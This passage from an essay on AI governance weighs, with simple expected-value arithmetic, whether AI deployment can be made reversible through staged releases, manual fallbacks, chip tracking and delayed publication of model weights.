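Both models assume that a technology is safe if no harm has appeared, which is doubtful for slow harms. Suppose the harm in the first example takes more than one period to show. People who deploy the technology can't tell in time whether it is harmful, so they keep using it and can expect 2.5 in each period. The total is 5, the same as if withdrawal were impossible, so the right to withdraw is worth nothing to them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly warns that, during rapid progress, hard-to-reverse decisions could come faster than institutions can learn by trial and error.

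Waiting has the same weakness. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, points out that delay helps only if people expect to decide better later or expect the action to become more beneficial. A pause without research would meet neither condition. Acemoglu and Lensman also ignore people's dislike of risk, although they cite work by the economist Charles Jones in which that dislike largely determines whether to accept a small chance of extinction in return for faster growth.

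### Keeping withdrawal possible

People can also try to make deployment reversible. In the first example, that raises the value of the best choice from 7.5 to 10 if the truth emerges anyway, and from 5 to 10 if it emerges only through use. Measures that keep withdrawal possible are therefore worth up to 2.5 in the first case and 5 in the second. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* applies a similar idea to governments, which risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and losing their chance if they act too late. It recommends building the capacity to govern AI now, even to readers who are optimistic about AI.

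Suppose a company first releases a system to a tenth of its users, who are enough to reveal any harm but can't give the system up. The first period is then worth 0.25 instead of 2.5. In the second period, the chance that the technology is harmless contributes an expected 7.5, and the tenth who are stuck with it if it is harmful subtract an expected 0.5. The total is 7.25, compared with 5 for releasing it to everyone at once. If the chance of discovering harm is only a tenth, as in Gans's model, the total falls to 3.2, which is worse than full release. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, written for a general audience, Gans prefers small-scale experiments to a pause because they can reveal harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

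The strongest objection is that small releases miss the harms that matter most here. If none of 30,000 users suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be 1 in 10,000, which would mean 90,000 cases among 900 million users. Harms that depend on everyone using AI, such as a profession ceasing to train beginners, would not appear in a small trial. People outside the trial also go without the benefits while it lasts. Even a careful company may be unable to run a long trial, since open models catch up with closed ones in about four months.

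Employers can keep a fallback by having staff do some of the work without AI. If staff do a fifth of it by hand in the first period, employers give up a fifth of that period's expected gain, or 0.5. If that is enough to make withdrawal possible, the total is 9.5. Employers can stop the practice once they know the system is safe. But the practice may harm the people being served. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps in more patients with AI than without it, so a regular day without AI could lead them to miss growths. Pilots avoid this problem by practising emergencies in simulators, and doctors could practise on recorded examinations. That still takes time, and competitors who skip it will be cheaper until something goes wrong.

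The fallback could be another kind of AI instead of manual work. Gans recommends public funding for kinds that the market neglects, so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant kind proves harmful. He compares this with nuclear power, where military needs shaped the choice of reactor. But nobody knows which alternative will be safer, and a design that few people use may have undiscovered faults.

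Governments can also reduce the harm itself, through better cybersecurity, retraining or tools against misinformation. If the harm in the example were 15 instead of 30, deploying would be worth 13.75 with withdrawal and 12.5 without it, compared with at most 7.5 for waiting, so irreversibility would hardly matter. Gans suggests, for example, a digital library of historical records with timestamps that nobody can alter, so that later forgeries would stand out. Such preparation works only for harms that people have anticipated.

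Barnett suggests that new AI chips should report their location securely and stop working if they can't, which would make them easier to track. Governments would discourage direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead. They would also use export controls to keep chip manufacturing in few places. Tracking would not halt any AI development today, and Barnett calls the present cost of such policies relatively small but gives no figures. He also accepts that methods for checking what a chip is doing are still prototypes and would have to withstand attacks by states.

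The most serious objection is that keeping chips in a few large data centres, though it makes them easier to inspect, leaves everyone else dependent on the owners. Barnett lists the influence of AI companies as a threat to future restraint. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, to prevent a concentration of power that would be hard to reverse. Both proposals aim to preserve options, but governments can't fully pursue both. Tracking chips that many countries own would be a compromise, but it would require more inspections and agreement from more governments. It would also not help a profession that had lost its skills.

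Limits on publishing model weights address the clearest case of irreversible deployment. A developer could first offer a model only through its own servers, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later if it found no serious problems. During the first stage, it could still switch the model off. The delay would mean losing whatever benefits open access would have brought in those months.

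Limiting the publication of models can have substantial drawbacks. Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and an office with its own copy of a model can keep using it whatever the supplier decides, although publication also means that no one can withdraw the model. A limit in one country also achieves little if developers elsewhere publish comparable models a few months later. The case for limits is strongest for capabilities that defenders can't quickly counter, such as help with making pathogens.
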